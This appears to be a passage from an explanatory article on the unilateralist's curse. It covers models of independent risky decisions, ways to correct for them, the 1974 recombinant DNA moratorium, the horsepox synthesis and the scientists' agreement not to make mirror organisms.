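If every group must agree, at least one blocks the beneficial experiment 58% of the time. The most pessimistic group now decides, which is the reverse of the original problem. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A group with a veto should therefore discount its own pessimism, much as a doubtful juror does under a unanimity rule.

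#### Sharing information

Averaging the estimates gives the best results in the table, but groups often can't do it. They may not know who else is considering the experiment, or they may be unable to explain their worries without revealing how to do something dangerous. Well-informed people can also still disagree after a long discussion.

#### Discounting one's own optimism

A group can become more cautious without contacting anyone. Its decision to run the experiment changes the outcome only if every other group refuses, so it should consider what those refusals would imply about the risk. If six of the seven laboratories have judged an experiment unsafe and one has judged it safe, there is a 78% chance that it is unsafe.

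Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate a group should require before going ahead when the true values of experiments also follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A group on its own should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but each of two groups should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above about 1. With four groups, the higher threshold cuts the chance that an experiment with V = −1 runs from 50% to 9%, while one with V = +1 still runs 94% of the time. To use this calculation, a group has to know roughly how many others there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this way.

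*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that informal accounts of the unilateralist's curse often leave out the assumption that each group naively follows its own judgement. Rational groups would reason like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors, and those with a favourable impression would go ahead only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 people who are each right 75% of the time decide separately whether to publish a risky paper, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a beneficial one. Each person with a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. Together they would then publish a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own impression, and withhold a beneficial one about 18% of the time. If they decided together by majority vote instead, they would be wrong less than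 2% of the time.

#### Deferring to a vote or an institution

Groups can also agree to obey a decision even if they still disagree with it. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action. They prefer deferring to existing laws or customs, or holding a majority vote. A group that can't arrange a vote can imagine how one would turn out and follow that result.

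Deciding who may vote is difficult. A laboratory that thought the experiment was dangerous may never have acquired the equipment for it, so a vote among laboratories able to run it favours the optimists. People who would be harmed by an accident also have a claim to vote. If one laboratory intends to go ahead however the vote turns out, the others have good reason to exclude it from voting.

Deferring to national law can move the problem from research groups to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an experiment may allow it. The US funding ban of July 2026, for example, cannot stop another government from supporting the same work.

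### When someone else is likely to do it

A group may argue that refusing is pointless because a rival will run the experiment anyway. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will do so, with the same results. The group's decision then matters only in the other 20% of cases. This reduces the expected gain and expected loss from going ahead by the same proportion, so the threshold B / (B + L) does not change. A second run can also make things worse, because two laboratories growing a dangerous virus have two chances of an accident. The argument works only if the group would run the experiment more safely than its rival, or if it matters who gets the results first. AI companies that train risky models because their competitors are doing so need to show that one of these conditions holds.

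Joseph Rotblat's experience shows how easily people can misjudge a rival. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and Britain's atomic bomb project followed. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His fear was still reasonable given what he knew in 1939, when other scientists were making similar discoveries.

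### Experiments on people who can act alone

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people behave when any one of them can make a risky event happen. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played economic games. In each case, everyone who could act shared the same goal but had different information.

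People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. This made them act too often, as the theory predicts. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes didn't act even when acting looked worthwhile. The tendency to act too readily was usually stronger, but fear of responsibility reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

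*Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of one of the games, describes the rules. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one player chooses B. Each player privately receives a clue that points to one box and is told the chance that the clue is right, which ranges from 51% to 100%.

A single player should choose B whenever the clue favours it, and would find the prize about 75% of the time. In a group of five, each player should choose B only if the clue is at least about 82% reliable. The group then finds the prize about 86% of the time. But if all five act on any clue that favours B, the group finds the prize only 62% of the time, less often than one player alone.

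To simulate the real players, Baldava assumed that they required an average reliability of about 76% in groups of three and 77% in groups of 40. The best cut-offs are about 74% and 96%. Baldava's figures are approximations, so they are weak evidence about the players' exact cut-offs. If they are close, players in small groups were about right and players in large groups hardly adjusted for group size.

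Fear of responsibility is an unreliable safeguard because it does not depend on what the other groups know. It may also stop people from acting when they should. The University of Zurich's *Deciding for others makes us less confident* describes research in which people trusted their judgement less when they were accountable for others, though they were just as competent. Real scientists also have incentives that the game left out, such as the chance to win a prize or grant by publishing first, which would make acting alone more tempting.

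### The case for acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done harm if people had always followed it. Much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also argue that the unilateralist's curse may once have been useful because it offset excessive deference to authority, and that scientists are now much less deferential.

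*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, treats this concession as decisive. Its examples of beneficial unilateral action include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. The essay argues that punishment, loyalty and the wish to conform already discourage people from acting alone, so another general warning would slow progress. It says opponents of an action should identify the specific harm they expect.

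One reader replied that the curse concerns people who share a goal, and Galileo and the Church did not share one. The same objection rules out Schindler and Tubman, because their opponents did not want the people they rescued to be free. Semmelweis is a better example, since other doctors presumably also wanted their patients to live. But if he had been wrong, the doctors would have lost little by washing their hands, and they could have stopped at any time.

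The size of the possible loss explains much of the disagreement. In the running example, if an unsafe run loses less than about three times what a safe run gains, letting any of the seven laboratories go ahead alone is better than a majority vote, because the extra runs do more good than harm. Most new ideas and many inventions probably meet this condition, but an experiment that could start a pandemic does not. The essay's demand for a specific harm is reasonable when people have experience of similar cases, but it is harder to meet when the risk is poorly understood.

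Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that society often already controls the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to detect those effects. A single city is unlikely to start cooling the planet, since countries usually negotiate over such decisions.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He gives gain-of-function research as an example, because its supporters relied on internal reviews and like-minded colleagues, a system designed for ordinary research. His response therefore gives most scientists a reason to worry less about the curse, but not those who propose experiments whose risks are poorly understood and possibly catastrophic.

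### The 1974 moratorium and Asilomar

In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The scientists there broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger.

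The agreement was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments yet, and the scientists who called for the pause were also holding back their own work. They asked for a delay of months, followed by a meeting to decide what to do next. No disaster occurred, but that does not show that the moratorium prevented one, and many biologists later thought the early fears had been exaggerated. If they were right, the pause was a short false no-go.

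### The horsepox synthesis

No such agreement existed when a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA bought from a company. The team published its methods in January 2018, raising worries that someone could use similar methods to make smallpox, which survives only in two secure laboratories. Gregory Lewis asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (2018) whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred goes ahead with work the rest would leave alone.

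This case fits the theory in one important way, because a single team could make the method available to everyone by publishing it. Lewis and colleagues note that other researchers might have held back for security reasons, but nobody knows how many capable teams considered the project and rejected it. The work was also part of an effort to develop a commercial vaccine, so the common good was not the only motive.

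Experts also disagree about how much danger the publication added. Pandora Report's *Policy case study synthesis of horsepox virus 2018* (2024) points out that repeating the work takes advanced skill, and that horsepox is 98% identical to vaccinia, the virus in the original smallpox vaccine. That is reassuring about horsepox, but less so about the method. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, was more concerned about the information, because news reports about the published method explained its implications. He also warned that most DNA companies were outside the existing system for screening orders for dangerous sequences.

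Ordinary review might not have stopped the publication. According to Pandora Report's analysis of how US rules would apply, an institution would check the work for the risk of accidental exposure, but would assess possible misuse only if its own procedures went beyond federal policy. Once others have read a method, the laboratory can't withdraw it, even if it stops growing the virus.

### The agreement not to make mirror organisms

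Many of life's molecules are left-handed or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and natural predators might be unable to digest it. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists raised the alarm. Their warning at the end of 2024 described mirror organisms as a risk to humanity's existence (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

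Several of the people best placed to make mirror cells then gave up the idea. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes a 2025 news story in which the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in developing mirror cells had agreed not to. Many of the nearly 100 scientists and ethicists who met in Paris that June felt that self-regulation was not enough.

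The scientists had an advantage over those who objected to the horsepox work because they acted before the experiment was possible. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, writes that mirror life does not exist yet but might be possible in 10 to 30 years. The scientists also give up little under the agreement, since there is no obvious practical need for a whole mirror organism. But the agreement has to last much longer than the 1974 moratorium and cover people who have not yet entered the field.

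By July 2026 it was clearer that the agreement had limits. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might expect. Individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, and scientists have already made mirror proteins and enzymes, so people have to decide where useful chemistry becomes a step towards a living cell. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that scientists and security experts define that boundary in advance. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban or at least heavy restrictions.

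The US funding ban covers mirror organisms, but in other countries, mainly voluntary restraint and national rules limit what laboratories do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could help prepare for government action. It also raises the possibility of regulating the key technologies needed to make mirror bacteria.

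Such controls could limit the number of groups able to run the experiment, which matters even if almost every group keeps the agreement. If each capable laboratory independently has a 1% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five laboratories and 63% with a hundred.
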